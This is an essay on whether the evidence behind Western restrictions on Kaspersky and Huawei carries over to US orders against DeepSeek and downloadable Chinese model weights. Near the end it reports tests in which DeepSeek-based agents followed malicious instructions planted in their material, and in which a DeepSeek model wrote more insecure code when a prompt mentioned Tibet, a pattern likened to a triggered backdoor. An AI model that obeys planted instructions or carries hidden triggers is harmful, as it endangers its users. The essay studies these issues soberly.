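# Kaspersky, Huawei and the Trusting-Trust Problem as Precedents for Foreign AI Models

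## Kaspersky, Huawei, Thompson's compiler and the downloadable model

Since 2012 the United States and several of its allies have restricted technology from companies in rival states, arguing that nobody could check it well enough to trust it. The two best-known targets are Kaspersky, a Russian maker of antivirus software, and Huawei, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment. The governments published no proof of sabotage in most of these decisions. In 2026 the American government extended the practice to DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of AI models. DeepSeek's models, like those of most leading Chinese developers, are files that anyone can copy, keep and run offline. People who work on technology policy disagree about how much the older cases can teach about such files.

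### The three precedents

Kaspersky, founded in Moscow in 1997, sold antivirus software to households, companies and government offices around the world. Antivirus software checks files for known malware as the computer opens them and watches running programs for odd behaviour. Because malware tries to hide from ordinary programs, antivirus makers run part of their product in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory, files and devices. This kernel-level access lets the product reach everything on the machine. The product also downloads new malware descriptions from its maker, often several times a day, and can send suspicious files back for analysis. Installing Kaspersky therefore gave a company in Moscow a view of every file and a standing way to change the software. Any antivirus maker gets the same access, but critics objected to a Russian company having it.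 Their objection grew stronger in 2017, when press reports said that Russian spies had used the software to find secret American files. The company denied helping any government.

Huawei, from Shenzhen, sells the equipment that phone companies use to build their networks. A mobile network has a core and a radio access network. The core is a fairly small set of central computers that check who each subscriber is, route calls and data, and record who contacted whom and where. The radio access network is the thousands of antennas and base stations that connect phones to the core. Someone who controls the core can see or stop nearly everything, while a compromised base station exposes mostly its own neighbourhood. Britain at first relied on that difference. In January 2020 it barred Huawei from the core but let it supply up to 35% of the radio access network. Australian officials had already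 rejected the distinction in 2018. They argued that in fifth-generation (5G) networks, core functions become software that operators can move towards the edge of the network, so a supplier there may end up close to the sensitive parts anyway.

Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a program called a compiler translates it into a binary, which the computer runs. In his Turing Award lecture, published in 1984 as *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Unix co-creator Ken Thompson described a compiler that plants a backdoor (a hidden function that acts against the user) in the program that checks passwords. The compiler also plants its own alteration again whenever somebody rebuilds it, even though the source code of both programs looks clean. Thompson concluded that checking source code, however thoroughly, cannot protect people who run code somebody else produced.

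### From the 2012 House report to the DeepSeek orders

In 2017 the Department of Homeland Security told federal agencies to remove Kaspersky's products. That directive led to the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), according to Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion And Removal Order Against Acronis AG*. The act created a council of agencies that looks for risky suppliers and recommends excluding or removing them. The Secretary of Homeland Security then decides for civilian agencies, the Secretary of Defense for the military and the Director of National Intelligence for the intelligence agencies. The first order came in September 2025, almost seven years after the act passed, and applied to Acronis, a Swiss company that sells data-protection software.

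DeepSeek came next. Individual agencies and states had been blocking its service since January 2025, NDTV Profit reported in *US Bars China's DeepSeek From Federal Contracts, Orders Removal From Agency Systems*. The Homeland Security order took effect on July 24, 2026, but the department did not publish it until October 20, according to The Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026). The order applies to federal civilian agencies and their purchases. Private businesses and individuals in the United States may still use DeepSeek, The Korea Times noted in *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). The Department of War and the Director of National Intelligence issued their own orders without giving reasons, according to Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek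 AI* (2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2012 | The House Intelligence Committee advises American carriers to avoid Huawei and its Chinese rival ZTE |
| September 2017 | Homeland Security tells civilian agencies to remove Kaspersky products |
| December 2017 | Congress writes the federal ban on Kaspersky into law |
| August 2018 | Congress bars federal agencies from buying Huawei and ZTE equipment |
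| August 2018 | Australia shuts Huawei out of its 5G networks |
| December 2018 | Congress passes FASCSA |
| May 2019 | Executive Order 13873 lets the Commerce Department block technology linked to foreign adversaries |
| January 2020 | The European Union publishes its toolbox for 5G security |
| July 2020 | Britain reverses itself and orders Huawei out of its 5G networks by the end of 2027 |
| March 2022 | Germany's cybersecurity agency warns against Kaspersky software |
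| June 2024 | The Commerce Department bans Kaspersky sales and updates in the United States |
| January 2025 | A Pentagon agency begins to block DeepSeek |
| February 2025 | Three South Korean ministries block DeepSeek on government computers |
| September 2025 | The Director of National Intelligence issues the first FASCSA order, against Acronis |
| July 2026 | Homeland Security issues its order against DeepSeek |
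| October 2026 | Homeland Security publishes the order |

### What a model file contains

A language model consists mostly of weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine what the model does. Large models often have hundreds of billions of them. Qwen3.8-27B, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in August 2026, has 27 billion. At two bytes each, they fill about 54 gigabytes. Rounding them to half a byte each shrinks the file to about 14 gigabytes, small enough for a good home computer. The download usually also includes a short configuration file that describes how the weights fit together, and a vocabulary that assigns a number to each of the tokens, or word fragments, in which the model handles text.

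The downloaded model files do nothing until other software loads them. Programs such as llama.cpp or vLLM, which come from open-source projects outside China, read the configuration, arrange the weights in tables and run the arithmetic. The software splits the user's text into tokens and turns each into a list of numbers. Each layer then multiplies those lists by tables of weights and applies a simple fixed function, roughly y = f(Wx), where x is the layer's input, W is a table of weights and y is the output passed to the next layer. The last layer produces a score for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

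The weights by themselves cannot open a file or contact a server, but there are two qualifications. First, some older file formats can carry executable instructions along with the numbers, and some models come with extra program code that the user has to agree to run. DoorDash, the American delivery company, told congressional investigators that it guards against this by accepting only secure file formats and checking model files against cryptographic hashes (Uren, 2026, *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*). A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. A match proves that the file is the one the developer published, but nothing about how the model behaves. The second qualification is becoming more important as users connect models to tools that carry out the commands the models write. A connected model can do whatever its tools allow, and DoorDash says it treats the actions its models propose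 as untrusted.

Nobody can work out a model's behaviour by reading its weights. A patient expert can reverse-engineer a binary because every machine instruction has a fixed meaning, such as comparing two values or jumping to another instruction, but a single weight has no such meaning. The developer did not write down the model's habits. Training adjusted all the weights together until the outputs came out right, and a given habit may depend on millions of them. Researchers have found patterns inside models that correspond to recognisable concepts, but no one can yet list everything a large model will do. Testing shows only how the model responds to inputs the tester thinks to try. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^50 possible prompts of just ten tokens, and real prompts run to thousands.

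Specialists prefer the term "open-weight model" to "open-source model" because anyone can download the weights, but the developer usually keeps the training data and training process private. In *The ATOM Report*, a survey of who uses these models, Lambert and Brand (2026) call "open-weight" the most precise term in use. The Open Source Initiative argues in *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* that public availability does not necessarily mean meaningful openness.

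### Hosted and self-hosted

The same weights can be used in two ways. A hosted model runs on someone else's servers, and the user reaches it through an app or a programming interface. Whoever runs the servers receives every prompt, can store it, and can change or withdraw the model at any time. A self-hosted model runs on the user's own or rented computers. Prompts stay there unless the user's software sends them elsewhere, and the model file stays as it was when downloaded.

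A government can cut off foreign access to a model hosted by a company under its control. On June 12, 2026, the U.S. Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, in an unpublished letter, to suspend foreign access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Most of the world lost access for about three weeks, according to The National Law Review, which contrasts these models with Chinese ones that customers can download and host anywhere. Beijing could likewise order a Chinese company to close its service, but it could not recall copies that customers had already downloaded.

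Much use falls in between. An American cloud company can download Chinese weights and run the model in a data centre in Virginia. Its customers use a hosted model, but their prompts go to the American company. Statistics on "Chinese models" often mix this use with traffic to servers in China, which raises different worries. Homeland Security's published reasons against DeepSeek, as NDTV Profit summarised them, focus heavily on the Chinese-hosted service: servers under Chinese law, personal data from account registration, and prompts that could carry government information abroad.

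### How widely people use Chinese weights

Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, is the largest Chinese developer by downloads. The other most important developers are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (Kimi), Z.ai, also known as Zhipu (GLM), MiniMax and Xiaomi (MiMo). Stanford researchers listed more than a dozen Chinese organisations that publish strong open-weight models, including Tencent, Baidu, ByteDance and Huawei itself, according to The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*.

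Most figures on the use of Chinese models come from Hugging Face, the American website where developers publish and download models. Lambert and Brand tracked about 1,500 of the main open language models there. By their count, Chinese models passed American ones in late July 2025 and had reached 1.15 billion cumulative downloads by March 2026, against 723 million for American models. In its spring report of March 17, Hugging Face (2026) put the Chinese share of all downloads over the past year at 41%, more than any other country's. The Stanford researchers had found 17.1% for August 2024 to August 2025, with the United States at 15.8%. Part of the gap between the two Chinese shares is real growth. Part probably depends on whether a count includes uploads by individuals and groups without a clear home country, which make up about half of all downloads.

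Hugging Face's summer report of August 14 gave about 2.045 billion downloads in 2026 for Qwen alone, compared with 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's. *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), from the Chinese trade-promotion body CCPIT, repeated this figure and also gave a cumulative total of 3 billion across all platforms. Fortune (2026) also reported 3 billion, but for the past six months. These two accounts of the 3 billion figure cannot both be right. The Hugging Face number is safer to use because the site publishes its counters.

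Downloads are a weak measure of use. Lambert and Brand count any request to the server that holds the model files as a download, so an automated test that fetches a small model every night adds hundreds a year, while a company that downloads a model once and runs it for a year adds one. According to *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, the summer report attributes 83% of all-time downloads, among models of known size, to those with under a billion weights, and 1% to those with over 100 billion. The largest Chinese model of 2026, as of July, had 2.78 trillion weights. At two bytes per weight, that is more than five terabytes, which only an organisation with a data centre, or the money to rent one, can run at a useful speed. Most people who use the strongest Chinese models therefore probably use them on someone else's servers.

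Traffic figures include that kind of use. They usually come from OpenRouter, an American service that passes requests on to many different models. In August 2026, 60% of the tokens that American users requested through it went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese, according to a November report by the House select committee on China and the Republicans of the House Homeland Security Committee, which Uren describes. In the latest week available as of December 3, Chinese developers had 73% of all OpenRouter tokens and American ones 19%, according to UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup*, which relays a CNBC report. Developers who use a router can switch models easily and tend to chase low prices, so these shares surely overstate the Chinese position in the whole market. Analysts at the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, found that American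 apps still had 81% of AI app downloads in the third quarter of 2026. However, OpenRouter's records omit all self-hosted use, which could make them understate the Chinese share.

Price explains much of the demand. The House investigators found that American models could cost up to 30 times as much per token. In its newest report, published on November 30, Hugging Face (2026) found that the best open models are only two to five months behind closed models with similar scores, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026), a Chinese news summary. In one software engineering test, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 solved 69% of the tasks at an average cost of $3.99 each, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved 70% at $13.41.

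Developers also build new models by training published Chinese weights a little further on their own data, then releasing or selling the result. Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 derivatives of Qwen in March 2026. Constellation Research quoted 151,448 from the summer report, and the fall count passed 170,000. Anysphere, the American company behind the programming tool Cursor, based its model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The United Arab Emirates built its K2 Think model on Qwen, and Singapore moved its national model to a Qwen base, according to The National Law Review. A buyer may therefore run Chinese weights under an American or Singaporean name, which makes a ban on a supplier harder to apply than it was for Huawei-branded equipment.

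### The question for weights

Governments distrusted Kaspersky and Huawei for several reasons, only some of which apply to a model file. Kaspersky's product had kernel-level access, an update channel (a way for the supplier to change the product after installation) and a live connection to its maker. A self-hosted model needs none of these. Phone companies ran the networks that contained Huawei's equipment, but they depended on Huawei for patches and spare parts. Replacing the equipment took them years and a great deal of money. A user can often replace one set of weights with another in an afternoon, though this may be harder for a company that has built its products around one model.

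Model weights are more opaque than Huawei's equipment or Kaspersky's software. Both companies could offer their source code to outside inspectors, but an AI developer has no source code for the model's behaviour, and the buyer cannot know what went into the training. Chinese law also applies to the people who train a Chinese model, whatever happens to the file afterwards.

The House report warned that risks grow as Chinese models become more capable and that ordinary security evaluations might miss them. Uren found this part of the report "a bit handwavy" and argued that any AI system carries hard-to-detect risks, which companies should plan for wherever the model was made. A model can be called untrustworthy because nobody can fully review it, which is as true of American models as of Chinese ones, or because its supplier has a motive to exploit that fact or a government that can force it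 to. A case against foreign weights has to establish both, and also that the supplier has some way to benefit from a file that may never contact it again. Which reasons for distrusting Kaspersky and Huawei still apply to such a file, and which depended on features it lacks?

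## What was shown and what was alleged against Kaspersky and Huawei

Kaspersky and Huawei both had access that a spy would want. It is much harder to establish whether anybody used it against customers, partly because people arguing about the two companies mean three different things by "evidence".

A documented hostile act is one in which the supplier, or a state working through its product, spied on or sabotaged a customer, and outsiders can check the record. That record might be a court's findings, a repeatable technical analysis, an authentic internal document or an admission. A documented capacity is an ability to do such a thing, which outsiders can check in the same way, whether or not anybody has used it. An inference from the supplier's country is the conclusion, based on the home government's laws, intelligence services and hold over companies, that the supplier would do harm if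 that government told it to.

Much of the case against both companies comes from unnamed officials talking to reporters. Officials who allege that spies used a product may well be right, but outsiders cannot check the claim, however many newspapers repeat it.

Nearly every supplier of antivirus software or network equipment, including the American ones, has the capacity to spy. That capacity gives a buyer a reason to prefer one supplier to another only when combined with an inference about the supplier's government. The inference has some value, because an official choosing equipment for the next fifteen years cannot wait for a hostile act to come to light, and a well-run operation might never be discovered.

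### The files on an NSA employee's computer

On October 5, 2017, the Wall Street Journal published the accusation that hurt Kaspersky most, which involved files from the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic spying agency. Lubold and Harris (2017), in *Russian Hackers Stole NSA Data on U.S. Cyber Defense*, reported that hackers working for the Russian government had stolen details of how the United States breaks into foreign networks and defends its own. An NSA contractor had taken the files home, and the hackers "appear to have targeted" him after spotting the files through his Kaspersky antivirus. The reporters attributed all this to "multiple people with knowledge of the matter". Kaspersky denied any involvement, according to the Associated Press story in the Portland Press Herald.

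The accusation is that an NSA worker kept secret files at home, Kaspersky's product found them, and Russian hackers learned of the find and then took the files. The public record supports the claims about the worker and the product fairly well, but it contains almost nothing checkable about the hackers.

Nghia Hoang Pho pleaded guilty on December 1, 2017 to keeping national defence information at his home in Ellicott City, Maryland. He had worked since 2006 as a developer in Tailored Access Operations, the NSA unit that builds hacking tools, and had taken secret material home from 2010 until March 2015. In September 2018 he received a sentence of 66 months. The Justice Department mentioned neither Kaspersky nor Russia when it announced the plea (*Maryland Man Pleads Guilty to Willful Retention of National Defense Information*) or the sentence (*Former NSA Employee Sentenced to Over 5 Years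 in Federal Prison*). The complaint against Pho did not cover what happened to the files either (Krebs on Security, 2017). The link between Pho and Kaspersky came from officials who spoke anonymously to the New York Times.

At the sentencing, the prosecutor said that Pho had compromised some of the country's most closely held types of intelligence and had forced the NSA to abandon important initiatives. Another official said that Pho had put capabilities and methods at risk and made some of them unusable. Both statements are consistent with a theft by Russian hackers, but also with the NSA giving up its tools because it could not rule out a theft.

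The evidence about the product comes from Kaspersky Lab's own *Investigation Report for the September 2014 Equation malware detection incident*, published in November 2017, which describes a search through the company's old alerts. Antivirus products look for signatures, patterns that mark a known piece of malware. In 2014 Kaspersky was hunting a very skilled group of hackers that it called the Equation Group, which most specialists identify with the NSA, and it had sent out test signatures that reported matches silently. The signatures were poor, and one produced nearly 1.5 million alerts in a single month. The investigators started with the rarest alerts and worked upwards until they came to a computer on a Verizon connection around Baltimore, where the product had flagged 37 different files.

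Somebody there had plugged in removable drives that held Equation tools, and the product automatically sent the company copies of the files it flagged. An analyst opened one of them, a compressed archive, and found source code for the tools and four Word documents with classification markings. The analyst told Eugene Kaspersky, the founder and chief executive, and the company deleted the archive at his request. Its investigators could not name the computer's owner. They dated the episode to between September and November 2014, whereas the Journal had put the theft in 2015. The place, the period and the type of file all fit Pho, though nobody has publicly confirmed that the computer was his.

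The company also suggested that other people might have broken into the computer. On October 4, 2014, the user had installed a pirated copy of Microsoft Office, and must have switched off the antivirus to do it. The copy contained a backdoor that Russian criminals had been selling since 2011. Over two months, the antivirus raised 121 kinds of alert on that machine unrelated to the Equation Group.

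Kaspersky wrote this report in its own defence, which is a reason to discount it. Even so, the company admitted in it that its antivirus software, while working as designed, had copied secret American documents from a private computer to Kaspersky. It also acknowledged that its software, like its competitors', can see any file on a machine it protects. The report therefore documents this capability without relying on an unnamed official.

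### The Israeli intrusion

Five days after the Journal's story, the New York Times explained how the Americans had reportedly found out. According to the Times text in the Anchorage Daily News, *How Israel caught Russian hackers scouring the world for U.S. secrets* (2017), Israeli intelligence officers had broken into Kaspersky's network in 2014 and watched Russian government hackers use the company's antivirus to search computers around the world for the code names of American intelligence programmes. The Israelis gave the NSA screenshots and other documents. All of this came from unnamed current and former officials.

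Kaspersky had found the intrusion itself in mid-2015 and published a technical report on it that June, without naming Israel. The break-in is therefore much better documented than what the intruders saw. The company replied that it had never helped any government spy and asked for verifiable information so it could investigate.

The intrusion weakens one part of Kaspersky's defence. The company's investigators found no indication that the secret archive had ever left its network. But the Israelis stole passwords, took screenshots and collected emails and documents inside that network for months before anybody noticed, so Kaspersky cannot give much assurance that it would have noticed another intelligence service.

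Kaspersky suggested that the Israelis might have misread what they saw. In 2015 one of its analysts wrote a signature to detect the TeamSpy spyware, which stole files with words like "secret" and "pass" in their names. The signature contained those words, so somebody looking at the analyst's screen could have mistaken it for a search for secrets. This could explain a suspicious screenshot, but not what the officials described, which was searches for American code names and results reaching Russian intelligence.

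Another Journal story, part of which a reader posted under Schneier on Security's *More on Kaspersky and the Stolen NSA Attack Tools* (2017), reported that American agencies had run controlled experiments. They tried to make the software respond as if it had found classified material on a computer they were monitoring, and the results persuaded officials that somebody was using Kaspersky to detect such material. Of all the evidence that officials mentioned to reporters, this would have been the easiest to turn into proof, because outside researchers could have repeated the experiments if the agencies had published the method.

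Nobody established whether Kaspersky's managers knew. The Times reported that Russian hackers could in theory have exploited the product without the company's help, or that Russian intelligence could have placed its own people inside the firm. Experts on Russia added that a Russian businessman may feel unable to refuse a request for help from the security services. This is an inference from the company's home country.

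Western agencies had reasons both to know the danger of antivirus software and to dislike Kaspersky. The NSA forbade its analysts to use Kaspersky largely because it had exploited antivirus software for hacking abroad. Its British counterpart, GCHQ, singled out Kaspersky as a threat to its covert operations when it asked to renew a warrant for reverse-engineering commercial software, according to *Spotlight on security* by AV-Comparatives, a laboratory that tests antivirus products. Antivirus software that detects Western spyware hinders Western agencies whether or not it also helps Russian ones.

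The American government did not need to settle these questions before acting against Kaspersky. When Homeland Security ordered agencies to remove the software in September 2017, it argued that the Russian government, with or without the company's cooperation, "could capitalize on access provided by Kaspersky products". This argument rested on what the software's access made possible and on the company's home country. The Israeli material was reportedly behind the order, but the published reasoning did not depend on it. The same is broadly true of the published reasoning for the wider ban in 2024.

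### What the European institutions claimed to know

On June 13, 2018, the European Parliament adopted a resolution on cyber defence by 476 votes to 151, with 36 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Cyber defence*. Most of it dealt with joint military planning, but Security Affairs reported that paragraph 76 called on the European Union to ban from its institutions any programs and devices "confirmed as malicious", and gave Kaspersky as the example. Anna Fotyga, a Polish member, had added the company's name by amendment. The resolution had no legal force.

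Kaspersky Lab (2018) answered that the amendment rested on untrue statements, and it stopped working with European bodies to fight cybercrime until further notice. It pointed out that the European Commission had said in April that it had no indication of any danger from the product.

A member of the Parliament later asked the Commission what evidence there was. In April 2019 the Commission replied that it was "not in possession of any evidence regarding potential issues" with Kaspersky products and had not commissioned any reports on the matter, according to Arghire of the trade publication SecurityWeek. A majority of the Parliament had voted for the word "confirmed" when the Commission knew of no supporting evidence, though individual member states may have held intelligence that they did not share with the Commission.

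### Huawei and the 2012 House report

The American case against Huawei began in earnest on October 8, 2012, when the House Intelligence Committee published a report after an eleven-month investigation. The Washington Times (2012) wrote that equipment from Huawei and ZTE secretly sent data back to China and had flaws that let hackers in. The committee was more cautious in its published text. It mentioned odd incidents reported by American companies, acknowledged that it had not tried to review all the technical weaknesses of particular products, and left further material to a classified annex.

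The committee complained mainly that the companies had not answered its questions about their ownership, financing and dealings with the Chinese state and the Communist Party. It concluded that Huawei and ZTE "cannot be trusted to be free of foreign state influence". Both companies denied helping Beijing to spy, and a Huawei vice-president, William Plummer, dismissed the accusations as political. The case made public in 2012 was therefore mostly an inference from the suppliers' country, strengthened by their evasiveness. That evasiveness is some evidence against them, but a Chinese company might also keep quiet about the Party because discussing it with a foreign legislature would bring trouble at home.

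### Vodafone's routers

The best-documented technical complaint against Huawei came from Vodafone, a British-based phone company that wanted to keep buying from it. Vodafone's Italian business had bought home internet routers from Huawei since 2008. In April 2019 Bloomberg reported on internal Vodafone documents, in an article also carried by TechCentral. In a presentation from October 2009, Vodafone listed 26 open bugs in the routers, six of them critical, and asked Huawei to remove or block a telnet service. Telnet is an old protocol for logging in to a device remotely and giving it commands.

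In 2011 Vodafone hired an independent contractor, who rated the telnet service the greatest concern. Vodafone demanded its removal, and Huawei assured Vodafone that it had fixed the problem, but further testing showed that Vodafone could still start the service. Huawei then declined to remove it completely, because its factory used telnet to configure the routers and test their Wi-Fi, and offered to disable it after those steps. Bryan Littlefair, then Vodafone's chief information security officer, wrote at the time that Huawei was "agreeing to remove the code, then trying to hide it", and was now refusing to remove it.

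By 2019 Vodafone was defending Huawei against American pressure, and it rejected Bloomberg's interpretation. In a statement to the BBC, reported by 9to5Google, it said that the "backdoor" in the story was telnet, which many vendors used for diagnostics, and that nobody could have reached the service from the internet. A Huawei spokesman told Reuters that there was "absolutely no truth" in the suggestion that it hid backdoors. Vodafone found no evidence that customer data had been compromised and said the flaws were repaired in 2011 and 2012. People involved in the discussions told Bloomberg that flaws remained after 2012 and had also appeared in Britain, Germany, Spain and Portugal.

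Bloomberg's documents show that somebody who could reach the telnet service could have got into a customer's home network. They do not show that anybody at Huawei did so, and neither Vodafone nor its contractor claimed that anybody had. Whether Huawei left the service in place for the reason it gave remains in dispute.

### Why a flaw and a backdoor can look the same

A backdoor differs from a flaw only in the intention of whoever put it there, which the code does not show. For example, in 2003 somebody broke into a server that held a copy of the source code of Linux, the widely used operating system, and added two lines. They looked like a routine check on whether an unusual request came from root, the user with full control of the machine. C programmers write two equals signs to compare two values and one to change a value. The intruder wrote one, so the code made the user root whenever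 a program sent that request.

A reviewer who saw this line elsewhere would have taken it for one of the most common typing mistakes in C. The Linux developers knew it was deliberate because the change was missing from the project's main record of approved changes, so the proof of intent came from the file's history and not from the code. Outsiders who examine a commercial product usually don't have that history. This is one reason why British reviewers who spent years examining Huawei's source code reported many defects but could say little about motives.

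A hidden password that only its author could know is more suspicious than a flaw that anybody might find. A function is also more suspicious if it has no obvious use in manufacturing or repair, as is a fault that returns after the supplier has removed it. Stefano Zanero, a computer security researcher at the Politecnico di Milano, told Bloomberg that most backdoors "would be designed to look like a mistake". He thought the Vodafone flaws had all the characteristics of backdoors: they gave access, Huawei could deny having meant them, and they tended to come back in later versions. Eric Evenchick, of the security firm Atredis Partners, said that backdoors are common in home routers but that manufacturers usually fix them when customers complain. He called Huawei's case "very concerning".

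The disagreement can be framed as how much a discovery should change the odds that a supplier is hostile. The new odds equal the old odds multiplied by how often hostile suppliers would produce such a discovery, divided by how often honest ones would. If, purely for illustration, 60 of every 100 honest router makers and 80 of every 100 hostile ones leave a telnet service in place, finding telnet multiplies the odds by 80/60, or about 1.3, which is a small change. Hiding the service after promising to remove it should be rarer among honest makers, so discovering that raises the odds more. But a disorganised company whose factory depends on telnet could do the same.

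How likely people think sabotage is before they see the evidence depends mostly on their view of the supplier's government. Two people can read the same Vodafone documents, agree on every technical point and reach opposite conclusions because only one of them thought sabotage likely to begin with. Arguments that look purely technical therefore often include an inference from the supplier's country.

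### The claim about wiretap interfaces

In February 2020 American officials made their most specific accusation against Huawei, which concerned lawful interception, the means by which police tap a phone with legal permission. Governments around the world require telecom equipment to include this access (Meyer 2020, *Huawei poses a 5G spying risk*). Usually, authorised staff of the phone company enter a subscriber's number, and the network copies that person's calls and data to the police. The manufacturer should have no access once the phone company has taken over the equipment.

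The officials told the Wall Street Journal that Huawei had kept access to phone networks and could use it without the phone companies' knowledge. They said intelligence showed that Huawei had had this capability for more than a decade, according to Benton Institute's *US Officials Say Huawei Can Covertly Access Telecom Networks*. Robert O'Brien, the national security adviser, said on the record that Huawei could secretly access sensitive and personal information in systems it maintains and sells, as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *US says it has proof Huawei can spy on governments* (2020). The Register (2020) reported that the officials declined to say whether they had ever seen Huawei use the access.

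Huawei replied that it had never covertly accessed a telecom network, "nor do we have the capability to do so", as Android Authority (2020) reported. Lin (2020), in *Senior Huawei Official Acknowledges Ability to Clandestinely Access Mobile Networks*, argued that a company official had already conceded the capability in the Journal's story. Most phone companies give suppliers some remote access for maintenance, so the disagreement is probably about whether Huawei staff could use that access to reach the wiretap functions unseen. An engineer could test that on a particular network, but the Americans published no technical details that would make a test possible. They alleged a capability, and a named official backed the allegation, but they did not document it.

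Wiretap functions are dangerous whoever makes them. In 2004 and 2005, unknown intruders turned on the interception software in Vodafone's Greek network, which used exchanges from the Swedish company Ericsson, and listened to about a hundred phones, including the prime minister's. In 2024, American officials disclosed that hackers working for China had broken into several American phone companies, and the press reported that they had reached the systems for court-ordered wiretaps. The hackers did not need a Chinese supplier, so removing Huawei deals with only part of the risk that officials described in 2020.

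### Addis Ababa and Shenzhen

In January 2018 the French newspaper Le Monde reported that computers at the African Union's headquarters in Addis Ababa had sent data to servers in Shanghai every night, from the building's opening in 2012 until technicians noticed the traffic in January 2017. China had paid for the building and a Chinese state company had built it. Le Monde relied on unnamed people inside the organisation. China's ambassador to the African Union called the story absurd, and the African Union's own leadership denied it.

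Some months later, researchers at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, pointed out that Huawei had supplied much of the African Union building's computer network. Huawei answered that if any data had leaked, the leak had not come from its technology. If Le Monde was right, somebody working for China spied on the African Union through a building that China had given it. Huawei's involvement is inferred from its role as a supplier. The spies might have used Huawei's equipment, ordinary computers connected to it, or staff with a password. The African Union signed a new cooperation agreement with Huawei in 2019, a decision that may reflect its budget as much as its opinion of the evidence.

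The NSA's operation against Huawei's headquarters in Shenzhen is far better documented. In March 2014 the New York Times and Der Spiegel published documents that Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, had taken from the agency. They described how the NSA broke into Huawei's servers in an operation code-named Shotgiant. Its aims included finding links between the company and the Chinese army, and learning how to exploit Huawei's products so that the NSA could spy through them in countries that bought Chinese equipment but not American. Plummer remarked that the Americans were doing to Huawei what they had always accused the Chinese of doing through it.

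As the Times observed, the published documents did not settle whether Huawei was independent or a front for the army. The NSA had access to Huawei's systems, apparently for years, and no American official has since produced a document obtained through that access that shows Huawei spying for China. This is only weak evidence in Huawei's favour, because the NSA would have had good reason to keep such a document secret.

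There is thus clearer evidence that intelligence services attacked Kaspersky and Huawei than that the companies' own governments attacked others through them. This is partly because nobody has published a comparable set of files from Russian or Chinese intelligence. The evidence also shows that a hostile service can exploit an unwilling supplier, so a Huawei customer in 2010 had to consider American spying as well as Chinese.

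### What secret evidence does to the argument

Governments have good reasons for secrecy. Publishing the Israeli screenshots in 2015 would have revealed to Kaspersky which machines the Israelis controlled, and to the Russians which searches had been seen. For years American officials went further, arguing that they did not have to produce hard evidence about Huawei at all, until they shared the wiretap intelligence with Britain, Germany and other allies in late 2019.

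Withholding the details of a charge first harms the accused, who cannot answer it without them. Kaspersky searched its own records for an episode that resembled the newspaper reports and found one, but it had to guess whether it was the right one. The public cannot tell whether three newspapers had three sets of sources or the same few officials, so people fall back on their opinion of the accuser. The testers at AV-Comparatives observed that when a democratic government accuses a company, people commonly assume there must be some truth in it, and warned that the evidence may be thinner than people expect.

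Outsiders can learn a little from how allied governments act after seeing secret material. Britain reportedly had the details about wiretap interfaces by the end of 2019, and in January 2020 it still let Huawei into the radio access network, though not the core, where most interception functions sit. The decision makes sense if British officials believed the capability was real and containable. The decision would be surprising if they had seen proof that Huawei was already using the capability in networks like theirs. This is guesswork, because the decision also had to take account of money, trade and the lack of other suppliers.

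### The record on each company and on Chinese weights

| | Kaspersky | Huawei | Chinese model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile act | Several unnamed officials allege Russian spying through the product; outsiders cannot check it | Allegations about the African Union and others; outsiders cannot check them | No comparable public allegation about a downloaded file |
| Capacity | Documented, partly by the company's own admission | Documented for Vodafone's routers; asserted for wiretap interfaces | Documented weaknesses in behaviour; no documented use for the supplier |
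| Inference from country | Central to the published American reasons | Central since 2012 | Central |

The table doesn't show how plausible the allegations are. The one against Kaspersky is fairly strong because it is detailed, several officials told compatible versions, and the company has confirmed that its product collected such files. A reader could reasonably believe that Russian intelligence used the software and still have no view on whether Eugene Kaspersky knew. For Huawei, the public record supports the claims that its security was poor and that at least one customer felt misled. The most serious claim that its equipment was used in an attack is Bloomberg's 2021 account of a doctored software update in an Australian network in 2012, which again rests largely on people the public cannot question.

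The record on Chinese weights is shorter and of a different kind. Most of Homeland Security's published reasons against DeepSeek concern the service on Chinese servers. Anyone can test the weights, unlike Huawei's wiretap interfaces, and some tests have produced worrying results. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American government's testing body for AI, reported that agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) running on one DeepSeek model were on average twelve times as likely as those running on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their material. Nobody suggested that DeepSeek had intended this, and weak training would explain it.

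A test by the American security company CrowdStrike, published in November 2025, comes closer to the Vodafone dispute. CrowdStrike ran DeepSeek's R1 model on its own computers and asked it to write programs. The code had serious security flaws 19% of the time for ordinary requests, and about 27% of the time when the request mentioned that the program was for an industrial control system in Tibet. The mention of Tibet was irrelevant to the programming task, so this is roughly what a backdoor with a trigger would look like from outside. CrowdStrike nevertheless thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to write insecure code. It suggested that training for political conformity might have taught the model to associate such words with bad things in general, with poor code as a side effect.

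To settle the question, an investigator would need DeepSeek's training data and the instructions it gave its staff, neither of which it has published. These materials correspond to the approved record that exposed the Linux intruder.

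## The argument that a supplier can be compelled by its government

Governments that could not show what Kaspersky or Huawei had done argued instead from what Moscow or Beijing could make them do. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The supplier is subject to the law of a hostile state.
2. That law lets the state compel the supplier to help it in secret.
3. The product gives the supplier the means to harm its users.
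4. The state has a motive to use those means.
5. So the risk is unacceptable, and a buyer need not wait for proof of past harm.

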